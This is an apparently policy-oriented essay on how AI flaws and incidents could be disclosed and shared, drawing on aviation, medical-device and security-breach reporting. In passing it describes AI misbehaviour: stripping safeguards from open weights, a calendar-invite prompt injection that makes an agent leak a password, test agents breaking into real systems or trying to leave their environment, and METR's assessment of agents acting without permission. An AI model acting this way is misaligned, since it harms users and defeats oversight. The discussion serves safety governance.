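Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't recall the copies or force anyone to install a safer version. Publishing a flaw after a deadline still helps a hospital that uses the model in a chatbot, because its engineers can then add a filter, but it can't stop a criminal from using an old copy. That criminal may not need the published jailbreak, since anyone with the weights and enough skill can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. OpenAI tested this kind of retraining on gpt-oss.

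For open models, how a flaw should be disclosed depends more on who it can hurt. If an attacker can use it against other people's products, the companies running those products need to know quickly. If it only helps people misuse their own copies, defenders can do less with a warning, and the case for withholding the exact method is stronger.

A disclosure deadline is harder to set when a flaw affects several developers. Suppose five companies each have a 90% chance of fixing it within 45 days. If their chances are independent, the chance that all five finish in time is 59%. Waiting for the slowest would give each company less reason to hurry, but publishing on day 45 would often leave at least one company's users unprotected. The first public fix could also reveal the flaw to anyone who compares the model's behaviour before and after.

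CERT/CC already handles this trade-off in software and can negotiate the disclosure date with vendors. Coordination would be harder if the person who found the flaw had signed an NDA with one of the five developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that neither weapons bounty clearly allows participants to report the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

### Who decides how serious it is?

In software, a working attack that reads another customer's files is usually enough to show that a flaw is serious. It is harder to say whether a model's incomplete instructions for growing a virus would have helped anyone. Companies that run jailbreak bounties grade the submissions themselves, often by criteria that outsiders can't see. They also benefit from low grades, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

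Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. He reports that the developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. FAR.AI has personal contacts at these companies, and researchers without such contacts presumably do worse.

Anthropic agrees that the field has no accepted way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. In 2026 it published a draft scale for jailbreaks related to hacking, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A common scale would help, especially if an independent expert could hear appeals, but it would still miss some of what testers find. Cattell and Ghosh point out that many reports of bias don't meet the accepted definition of a vulnerability, though they may describe real harm to many people.

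CERT/CC's practice of publishing the vendor's objection next to its own assessment would suit these cases, because the two sides wouldn't have to agree on how to grade the flaw before the public heard about it.

### Does publication help attackers?

Coordinated disclosure can handle AI flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a 2012 study which found that attacks using a software flaw can multiply by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. But Mosk's own results are more encouraging. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Mosk compared 13 of these firms with Chinese technology firms that Anthropic's rules excluded.

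The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and took no longer to fix the flaws reported to them. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. The number of exploited flaws did not change even though disclosures rose, so the smaller share mostly reflects the larger total.

The project initially included confidentiality protections. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* quotes Anthropic as saying that its partners had asked for them, and that the company later adapted them so that important findings could reach people outside the project.

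Mosk's results are good evidence for publishing flaws that a vendor can fix. They are weaker evidence about publishing a jailbreak that still works on the day of publication. Mosk also could not observe whether customers installed the patches.

The hardest recent case involves flaws that no single company can patch. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and urged everyone to move faster to newer standards without these weaknesses. Both plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

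This is a good reason to delay publication, and software disclosure already allows for it. CERT/CC extends its deadline when a fix requires a change to a standard, and replacing the internet's cryptography is about the hardest change of that kind. Anthropic does publish some cryptographic findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail two improved attacks, neither of which affected any system in use.

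The December case gives weaker support to the NDAs used in AI testing. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the method but told the public that the weaknesses existed and what to do about them. Under the bounty terms, a researcher can't reveal even that much without permission. The companies were also reporting flaws in technology that everyone uses, so they had less to lose from the announcement than a developer whose own safeguards have failed.

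Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts the need for care over disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people trust modern cryptography largely because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can keep mathematical discoveries to themselves. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but the joint statement supports her doubt about secrecy. Two rival companies found weaknesses separately within months, and a third laboratory could do the same without telling anyone.

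Secrecy gives a vendor time to fix a flaw, but it becomes less useful the longer the fix takes. Project Zero therefore sets its disclosure date before it knows how the vendor will respond. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are consulting the government about what to disclose and when, but they have not given a date for publishing what they have withheld.

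## Could AI companies share incidents anonymously, as aviation does?

Coordinated disclosure works best when the person reporting a flaw had no part in causing it. But the people who know most about an incident or a near miss are often the ones who made the mistake, and they have good reasons to keep quiet. American aviation has had a way to get such people to report since the 1970s.

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance on the way into Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.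 The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 to provide one.

### From a pilot's mistake to a public record

Suppose a captain misreads a chart and flies 300 feet too low for a minute, but nobody is hurt. The captain reports the mistake on a form with a section for a name and contact details, called the identification strip. The form goes to NASA, which runs ASRS.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts then read the report within five working days. If it describes a continuing hazard, such as a misleading chart, they can alert an organisation able to fix it, without revealing who reported it. They may also phone the captain to clear up details. NASA then removes anything that could identify the people involved, sends back the strip and destroys the original report. If the first officer reported the same event, the analysts combine the two accounts.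 Reports they select for full analysis go into a database that anyone can search.

The returned strip proves that the captain filed the report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, promises not to use the report in enforcement. The FAA could still learn about the low flying from radar and find that the captain broke a rule. But under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine or suspend the captain if the mistake was inadvertent, the captain filed within 10 days, and the FAA has found no other violation by the captain in the previous five years.

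This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a pilot is unfit to fly. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. NASA also sends both kinds of report to the FAA, and it does not remove the names. It asks people not to send such reports to ASRS.

### Why NASA runs it

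The FAA started the programme in spring 1975 and agreed that August to let NASA handle the reports. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA, the FAA had recognised that its "regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage the aviation community" from trusting the scheme.

NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), cannot fine pilots. Its analysts include active and retired pilots, as well as retired controllers and mechanics, so they can recognise a hazard in a confused account. They are not allowed to work for the FAA or an airline while they do the job. The FAA helps pay for ASRS and says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. NASA cannot make anyone fix a problem, so ASRS depends on airports, airlines and the FAA to act on its alerts.

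Alerts from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) often lead to fixes. In 2023, after an alert about a confusing area of pavement at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for part of the taxiway. Another alert concerned two charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern, where aircraft circle while they wait. ASRS also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

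In its early days, ASRS received about 400 reports a month. It received 106,087 in 2023, and NASA says the monthly total now generally exceeds 10,000. In February 2026 it received 8,846, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and NASA issued 36 alerts. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

Not every report reaches the public database. An older InvestigateWest article reported that NASA fully processed only 20% of reports, and quoted the system's director as saying that funding had been flat since 1997. An AI scheme that attracted many reports would also need enough experts to read them.

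### Why voluntary reports cannot give a rate

Calculating an incident rate requires counts of both events and flights, and voluntary reports don't reliably provide either. A reporting programme for charter operators received 210 reports in January 2025 but 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that winter weather had raised the January figure and that flying may have become safer, but also that people may have reported less, and the totals don't show which explanation is right.

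The gap between reports and events was much larger around Reagan National airport in Washington, where an army helicopter and an airliner collided in January 2025, killing 67 people. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gives figures for both. From February 2020 to October 2024, pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport through their airlines' reporting programmes, or about 18 a year. Position data showed that helicopters and aeroplanes came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month.

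Michigan Public (2025) also gives the number of flights. There were 15,214 close encounters during 944,179 commercial operations, or about 1.6 per 100. A collection of pilots' reports could not have produced that rate.

Pilots may not have thought most of the encounters were worth reporting. In 85 of them (by coincidence, the same number as the reports), the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. That is about 26 a year, not far above the 18 reports a year. The reports may not describe the same events, but they were probably a better guide to the most dangerous encounters than the comparison with 390 encounters a month suggests.

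### Pooling flight data

Airlines also share data through a companion scheme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, operates it. Airlines contribute pilots' reports and recordings from their aircraft, which also capture events that no pilot noticed or chose to report. MITRE combines the data so that an airline can compare itself with the group without seeing a named competitor's flights.

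The Washington collision exposed weaknesses in this arrangement. ASIAS had access to the data on close encounters but did not actively monitor them. PSA, the airline involved, belonged to ASIAS but could not see those data, and the army did not participate.

The FAA had even more information. One of its automated systems flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but its reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions. After a near miss in 2013, local controllers had proposed moving or removing the stretch of helicopter route where the aircraft later collided, but the FAA did neither. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that the agency did not analyse the available data well enough or act in time.

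The NTSB wants a public database of close encounters between aircraft, because a small group with good data can still miss a hazard. It also wants the FAA to tell operators promptly when their aircraft are involved. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off airliners' collision alarms.

AI developers already keep transcripts of test runs, which are something like flight recordings. Anthropic could estimate how often Claude had broken into real systems during tests because it knew how many runs it had searched. But records don't reveal every incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The paper also finds that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses.

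### A weaker copy in American hospitals

American healthcare was among the fields that borrowed from aviation. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 allows hospitals to send reports of errors to patient safety organisations, which analyse them and advise on how to prevent them. The law makes this material confidential and keeps most of it out of malpractice cases.

The hospital system is more fragmented than ASRS. Dozens of patient safety organisations collect reports, so two hospitals with the same faulty drug pump may report it to different ones. National analysis depends on those organisations voluntarily sharing de-identified data in a common format. Researchers outside the system mostly get totals, whereas anyone can read individual accounts in the ASRS database. A nurse who reports an error also gets nothing like the FAA's waiver of penalties.

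The legal protection also proved less certain than it looked. The supreme courts of Kentucky and Florida ruled that hospitals could not use it to withhold records that state law already required them to keep. The rulings helped injured patients who wanted evidence, but made it harder for hospitals to know in advance what would stay confidential. An AI scheme could have the same problem if lawmakers promised confidentiality without saying how it fitted with existing record-keeping duties.

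### MITRE's scheme for AI incidents

In autumn 2024, MITRE launched an AI incident-sharing scheme. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) names ASIAS as one of the programmes the scheme was modelled on. According to MITRE (2024), anyone can report an attack or accident involving an AI system, and MITRE then considers their organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives anonymised reports. IT Brew (2024) describes this as an exchange of information for access. An independent researcher can therefore submit a report with no guarantee of seeing anyone else's.

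The companies that helped build the scheme included Microsoft, Intel, and several banks and security firms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not listed among them, or on the list that MITRE published in 2026. They may still belong to the group that receives reports, but the scheme appears to have developed around companies that use AI more than around those that build the most capable models.

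The public gets case studies through ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One describes a flaw in Ray, software for running AI workloads. Security scans left it out because of a dispute over whether it was a flaw or a feature, and attackers exploited it for seven months. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies and a first rapid response report on an emerging incident. It doesn't give the number of incidents members have shared in confidence, so outsiders can't tell how much members use the private exchange.

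The US government's July 2025 AI Action Plan proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks and other industries already have such centres, through which members warn one another about attacks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls for long-term reauthorisation of the government's cybersecurity agency to make an AI centre possible. It also proposes that NIST host a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on ASRS. The paper's lead author works for a company that insures AI, and insurers need incident data to set prices.

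NIST would be a sensible host in one respect, because it writes standards and does not punish companies. But officials reportedly withheld its 2024 red-teaming report for political reasons, so people who report incidents to NIST might want a legal guarantee that it would publish what it learned. Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans in August 2026 for a separate Shared AI Findings Exchange.

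### The Frontier Model Forum's private exchange

The largest developers already share some findings with one another. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to do so voluntarily, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In June 2026 testimony, the Forum's executive director listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026).

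The agreement covers flaws in models, threats such as theft or tampering, and dangerous abilities such as helping with weapons or hacking. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this has helped make their models safer. A jailbreak that a red teamer must keep secret under OpenAI's bounty terms could therefore reach Google or Anthropic if OpenAI chose to share it.

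Outside researchers and non-member developers, such as SpaceXAI and DeepSeek, have no such access. The public doesn't know how much members have shared and can't check whether it led to fixes. Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer legal protection for companies that share, and says these companies may also choose to brief governments.

| Scheme | Who contributes | Who sees detailed reports | What the public gets |
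|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Anyone in aviation | NASA's analysts | Searchable, de-identified accounts and a newsletter |
| ASIAS | Airlines and government | MITRE, with limited access for participants | Little of the underlying data |
| Patient safety organisations | Hospitals and other providers | The organisation that receives the report | Mostly totals |
| MITRE's AI scheme | Anyone | MITRE, with anonymised versions for accepted members | Selected case studies |
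| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies | Member companies | General descriptions of what members shared |

All four developers in the 2026 test incidents belong to the Forum, yet Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI's public announcement. Members may also have exchanged warnings in private. But the agreement may not have covered the fault at Irregular, which was an unintended internet connection at a supplier rather than a flaw in a model.

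Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could host an incident-sharing scheme, but it would not be independent of industry as NASA is.

### Hiding among five developers

De-identification works for pilots because there are so many of them. Suppose an ASRS record describes a mistake by a Boeing 737 pilot landing at a named airport in a given month. If 20 737s land there each day, that is about 600 landings in a month, each with two pilots, so there are up to 1,200 possible reporters. If the record also shows that the landing was at night, and a quarter of the landings were, about 300 remain. If it shows that there was fog too, and a tenth of those night landings were in fog, about 30 remain.

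Suppose an anonymous AI incident report could have come from only five developers. It describes a test in May of an agent that operates a web browser and reads its user's calendar. The agent followed an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation and sent a password to a stranger. All five companies have agents, but only three have one that uses a browser, only two of those agents can read calendars, and only one company was testing that feature in May. Anyone who knew this could identify the company from the report.

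| What the report says | Possible developers | What another developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent disclosed private data | 5 | Very little |
| A browser agent followed a hidden instruction and disclosed private data | 3 | Test its browser agent with hidden instructions |
| The instruction was in a calendar invitation | 2 | Try the same attack |
| It happened while testing a new feature in May | 1 | Nothing more |

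The intermediary could remove the date while losing almost nothing useful, because the date identifies the developer but doesn't help anyone prevent a repeat. The calendar invitation is the most useful part of the report, but only two companies have a calendar agent, so the one that didn't send the report can immediately identify the one that did.

Even three possible sources may be too few to keep a report anonymous. A journalist could ask all three companies whether the report was theirs, and two denials would identify the third even if it didn't answer. The companies could agree never to comment, as METR teaches its staff to do about access to models, but a company that hadn't filed the report would be tempted to say so if its customers were worried.

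Readers can also identify a developer by combining reports that wouldn't reveal it individually. If one report could have come from developer A, B or C, another could have come from C or D, and both mention the same unusual testing method, readers may conclude that C sent both.

Including every business that uses AI would enlarge the pool of companies reporting incidents, which would hide the identity of a hospital whose chatbot gave a dangerous answer. The company that made the model might still be identifiable, because three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

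De-identification would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. An alert about a painted X has to name Los Angeles airport, but thousands of pilots use that airport, so naming it reveals almost nothing about the reporter. Naming a flawed model, however, also identifies the company that made it. De-identification would work better for hazards that developers share, such as a faulty benchmark, an open-source tool or a testing supplier. A report about Irregular's network could have named Irregular without revealing which of its clients had noticed the fault.

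### What a vaguer report would lose

Calling the calendar incident "disclosure of private data" protects the developer but hides the cause, and each possible cause needs a different fix. The developer's filter may have missed the hidden text, the agent may have mistaken the text for the user's instruction, or the agent may have had access to passwords it didn't need.

To tell them apart, an investigator would need much of the information that makes a company recognisable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) asks for activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the system used, and notes that voluntary AI incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to list what a security incident report should contain.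 Its list also includes the agent's memory and level of autonomy. The experts warned that reports could leak and that attackers could target the reporting system.

An intermediary could keep the full report and publish only the check that other developers should make: "Test whether an agent with access to a calendar obeys instructions hidden in invitations." This warning describes a specific hazard without revealing that an incident took place. If the intermediary also issued warnings based on published research and its own tests, readers couldn't assume that any particular warning came from a developer's report.

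However, a developer is more likely to act on a warning if it knows that a real agent sent a real password to a stranger. Without that detail, the developer may give the check low priority. Researchers also couldn't study why the attack worked or compare it with other attacks. They might get controlled access to the full reports, but would then need to sign another NDA.

### Does confidentiality protect the careless?

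The argument for leniency is that everyone can learn from a reported mistake, not just the person who would have been punished for it. Pilots also often file out of self-interest, to obtain the waiver, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*. The growth from 400 to more than 10,000 reports a month is consistent with people trusting the system, although easier online forms and more flights could also explain some of it.

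The FAA's conditions answer much of the objection that a careless pilot can avoid a suspension by filling in a form. The waiver excludes deliberate violations. The FAA can also still use other evidence to put a violation on record, and the pilot then cannot use the waiver again for five years.

The same leniency is harder to justify for a company, because an incident may result from a deliberate decision rather than a momentary error such as a pilot misreading a chart. A developer could spend months deciding not to pay for better monitoring and still call it inadvertent when an agent causes an incident. Anonymity would also hide the incident from customers and anyone with grounds to sue.

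An AI scheme would also struggle to offer a comparable reward. The FAA's waiver is valuable because the FAA can take away a pilot's licence. AI developers have no such licence to lose, and they may worry more about lawsuits, customers and competitors. Their staff, red teamers and data workers worry about losing their jobs or being sued over an NDA, and a regulator can't remove those risks by itself. A law could protect them by exempting reports to the scheme from NDAs, even when nobody has broken a law. Without that, the scheme would mostly receive reports from companies that had already decided to share.

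The Washington collision also shows that confidential reporting can get information to a regulator without putting much pressure on it to act. Controllers at the airport felt comfortable using their confidential reporting programme, and people filed about 40 reports a year related to the airport. Yet some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues, and were willing to talk to NTSB investigators only because they had retired or soon would. To put pressure on companies to act, an AI intermediary would need to publish how many warnings it had sent and how many companies had responded, even if it didn't name them.

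CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes combining mandatory reports of certain incidents with voluntary reporting. Aviation already divides the work in a similar way. ASRS collects voluntary reports of near misses, and the NTSB investigates crashes publicly. AI doesn't yet have a dependable equivalent of the NTSB. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that existing rules do not reliably get incidents reported or independently investigated.

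If developers set up only anonymous reporting, they could use it for serious incidents that aviation would investigate publicly. An AI scheme should therefore exclude what ASRS excludes. A developer could report anonymously that its agent had tried to leave a test environment and failed. But if the agent got out and broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would need to know which company was responsible.

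## What do aggregate reports reveal and hide?

An aggregate report gives totals, rates or patterns from many cases without describing each one, so it can include incidents that would identify a company if reported alone. Security firms have published such reports for years, drawing on confidential client work. A firm that can't disclose how thieves broke into a named bank can still report what share of all the break-ins it investigated began with a stolen password.

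### How Verizon pools secret cases

The best-known example is the yearly Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) from Verizon, an American telecoms company. The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries. More than 22,000 were confirmed breaches, in which somebody obtained data without permission. Almost a hundred organisations contributed cases. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) lists police forces, forensic firms, law firms, insurers and Verizon's own investigators among the contributors.

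Suppose a forensic firm investigates a break-in at a hospital, where a gang tricked an employee into revealing a password, then locked the patient records and demanded a ransom. The firm leaves out anything that could identify the hospital and codes the rest in VERIS, a free vocabulary for describing incidents. It records the actor as external and the actions as "Social", "Hacking" and "Malware", each with a more specific variety. If the firm keeps its records in another format, Verizon converts them.

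According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), software then checks each record for gaps and contradictions, and analysts ask the contributor about odd results. A record normally needs at least seven details across 34 fields, although Verizon makes exceptions for confirmed breaches and for attacks that flood a system with traffic. The hospital becomes one case among 22,000, which protects it far better than anonymity could protect one of five AI developers.

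Readers still learn something they can use. In the 2026 edition, attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, making this the most common way in for the first time. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those under attack, down from 38%. A hospital can use those figures to decide to install patches faster, without knowing which organisations were breached.

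### What the percentages mean

Ransomware played a part in 48% of the breaches, but that figure isn't a company's chance of suffering a ransomware attack. The data include only attacks that succeeded, that somebody noticed, and that a contributor heard about. Failed attacks are missing, so the report can't show how often defences work. Verizon acknowledges this, and also that its contributors are a convenience sample rather than a representative one.

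Year-to-year changes in aggregate figures can also reflect changes in method. The share of breaches that began with stolen credentials fell to 13%, but Security Point Break (2026) notes that this was partly because Verizon had given pretexting, in which an attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story, its own category.

A category's share of breaches can also fall while its count rises. Errors by staff and others, such as sending data to the wrong person, made up 12% of breaches in the 2025 edition and 8% in the 2026 edition. But the total number of breaches covered rose from 12,195 to more than 22,000, so the number of recorded errors rose from about 1,460 to about 1,760. This increase doesn't show that people became more careless, because the number of cases also depends on who contributes data.

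When a record doesn't give the cause of a breach, Verizon leaves that breach out of its percentages for causes. If investigators know the cause of 60 breaches out of 100, and 24 of those 60 began with a missing patch, the published share is 40%. If 30 of the other 40 also began with a missing patch, the true share is 54%. The error is this large only if breaches with no recorded cause differ from the rest, and there is some reason to think they do.

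### When lawyers keep findings out of writing

American law lets a company keep its confidential communications with its lawyers, and material prepared because a lawsuit is likely, from its opponents in court. After a security breach, companies therefore often have an outside law firm hire and direct the forensic investigators, hoping to protect the findings in the same way.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied how this affects the investigations. They held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others. Early participants were uncomfortable being recorded, so one researcher took notes during the calls instead. They later sent all the participants a summary of the findings to check, and coded the 23 lawyers' answers to 24 questions.

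None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Two court rulings, over breaches at Capital One and Rutter's, had made many lawyers more cautious because they were unsure they could keep such reports from opponents in court. One of these lawyers used to get a written report about 75% of the time, but now went without one at least 75% of the time.

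The reports that do get written pass through the lawyers first. One lawyer's guidelines to investigators included "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want a report to call a particular server vulnerable. Lawyers were also wary of written recommendations, because if investigators list nine improvements and the client makes three, the other six could become evidence of negligence after the next break-in.

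Several lawyers said they were least likely to want a report when the client's security had been extremely poor, while companies with good defences were more likely to get one. The cases that others could learn most from are therefore the most likely to go undocumented, much as drug companies published their successful trials and left out the failures. Lawyers also routinely refused to give written findings to insurers, regulators and the police, so insurers struggle to work out which defences prevent break-ins, though they have the money and the motive to find out.

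The lawyers had a reasonable concern, since clients do get sued. Many thought a spoken briefing was enough for the client to fix its systems, and some complained that investigators' recommendations were boilerplate meant to sell more services. Investigators pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses to block, and that the person who heard the briefing may have left the company a year later.

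Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't show how common a practice is across the industry or prove what causes it. But they spoke to lawyers from 70% of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers, so the views they report are not fringe.

The study's evidence on tests done before a break-in is the closest to AI evaluation. Several lawyers tried to prevent security assessments that made a client look bad. One described an assessment so alarming that the testers were told to leave it as a draft. An AI developer that fears a lawsuit has the same reason to prefer a phone call to a written report, and if the evaluator agrees, there will be no report to redact or count in an aggregate.

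Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping incident investigations confidential whether or not a lawyer runs them, and in return requiring companies to disclose specified evidence and analysis. For AI, Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. They also want insurers to pool their incident data. They cite the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled malpractice claims to improve medical practice and, by their account, helped cause a sharp fall in deaths.

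### The FDA's hidden device reports

Pooled reports help only the people who can read them. Douglas Kwazneski, an American surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix when the surgical stapler locked up. These staplers cut and seal tissue at the same time, so a failure near a large blood vessel can kill. Kwazneski searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device failures, and found nothing. But in a survey of leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

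In 2019, KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed how widely the FDA had let manufacturers file reports outside its public database. Makers of about 100 devices could get an exemption from filing individual public reports of certain injuries and malfunctions, and sent the agency periodic spreadsheets instead. Deaths still had to be reported publicly. In 2016, the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden one.

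The programme began because about 15 staff had to review thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical, and a spreadsheet made it easier to spot a sudden rise. In the FDA's *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Shuren wrote that the agency had granted 108 exemptions since 1997, all for well-known risks that often already appeared on the product's label.

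But a surgeon can't tell how often a problem happens from a label that mentions the risk. Biomedical engineers who investigated device injuries or advised hospitals on purchases had never heard of the hidden reports, and neither had Robert Califf, who ran the FDA from 2016 to 2017. A consultant to device makers said that a sales representative could print out a rival product's public reports to win over a doctor, while a company with an exemption had few public reports of its own to explain.

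The FDA ended the programme in June 2019 and released the old files. KFF Health News counts 5.7 million reports, while the ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, counts more than 6 million. KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* counts about 56,000 hidden reports among the nearly 110,000 on surgical staplers from 2011 to 2018.

The public share of almost half overstates how much of the problem surgeons could have seen, because the total combines reports about staplers with reports about the staples, which companies filed separately. A search for staplers alone found only 18 injuries and malfunctions in 2011. The manufacturer Medtronic filed 1,000 public reports about staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended. Anyone relying on the public figures could have wrongly concluded that staples had become much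 more dangerous.

Nobody knows how many patients would have avoided injury if surgeons had seen the numbers. The FDA had seen them all along, but had kept staplers in its lowest-risk class, with tongue depressors and bandages. It began a safety review soon after the first KFF article and later moved staplers into a stricter class. The timing suggests that publicity led the FDA to act after years of confidential reports had not.

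Even public reports could mislead. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the organs, could file one public report of an "injury" and attach a spreadsheet with as many as 1,175 injuries alleged in lawsuits, so someone counting the reports would have counted only one.

The FDA's newer scheme still accepts quarterly summaries, but they are public and cover only malfunctions. Manufacturers must report every death and serious injury individually. The FDA says public records now also have a field for the number of events in a report. The old files remain outside the main database, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, so a doctor who searches only that database will still miss them.

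### METR's report on four AI companies

METR's aggregate *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without anyone's permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and described how its staff used and monitored AI.

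METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and could have any of it removed or anonymized. METR wrote the public report itself. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, and METR made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

Pooling helped here because a developer may refuse to let METR write that its own monitoring has a gap, but accept a statement that one of four developers has this gap. With only four, rivals may guess which one it is. But the public learns that the problem exists in the industry, and all four have a reason to check for it.

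METR acknowledged that any company could leave without an announcement at any time before it approved the use of its information. Suppose five companies had started and the one with the worst monitoring had left. The report on the other four could be accurate and still make the industry look safer than it was, and readers wouldn't know that anyone had left. A public list of the companies that started would prevent this, as a register does for drug trials, but it might also have persuaded some of them not to start.

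METR mentioned a redaction in the report only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this judgment was subjective and that companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note to readers. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction, partly to protect its relationships with the companies.

The admission that has attracted most suspicion is that METR sometimes "refrained from making an unflattering claim" when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Most careful researchers would cut such a claim, whomever it embarrassed, but METR doesn't say whether it would have cut an equally weak flattering one. A reader commented under the post that an evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which seems right as long as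 evaluations are voluntary.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. A customer choosing between Google and Anthropic therefore gets little help from the report, and a company with unusually good safeguards gets little credit for them. Avoiding comparisons may have persuaded the four rivals to take part. METR calls the exercise a pilot and says it was not designed to provide robust accountability. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

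### What the law makes companies report

A company can't quietly leave a legally compulsory scheme. Three laws now require AI companies to report some incidents, but they cover much less than what people would normally call an incident.

| Law | What companies must report | To whom | What the public gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An anonymised summary each year | In force since January 2026, with summaries from 2027 |
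| RAISE Act (New York) | The same kinds of incident | The state, within 72 hours | Yearly reports from a new oversight office | Takes effect in January 2027 |
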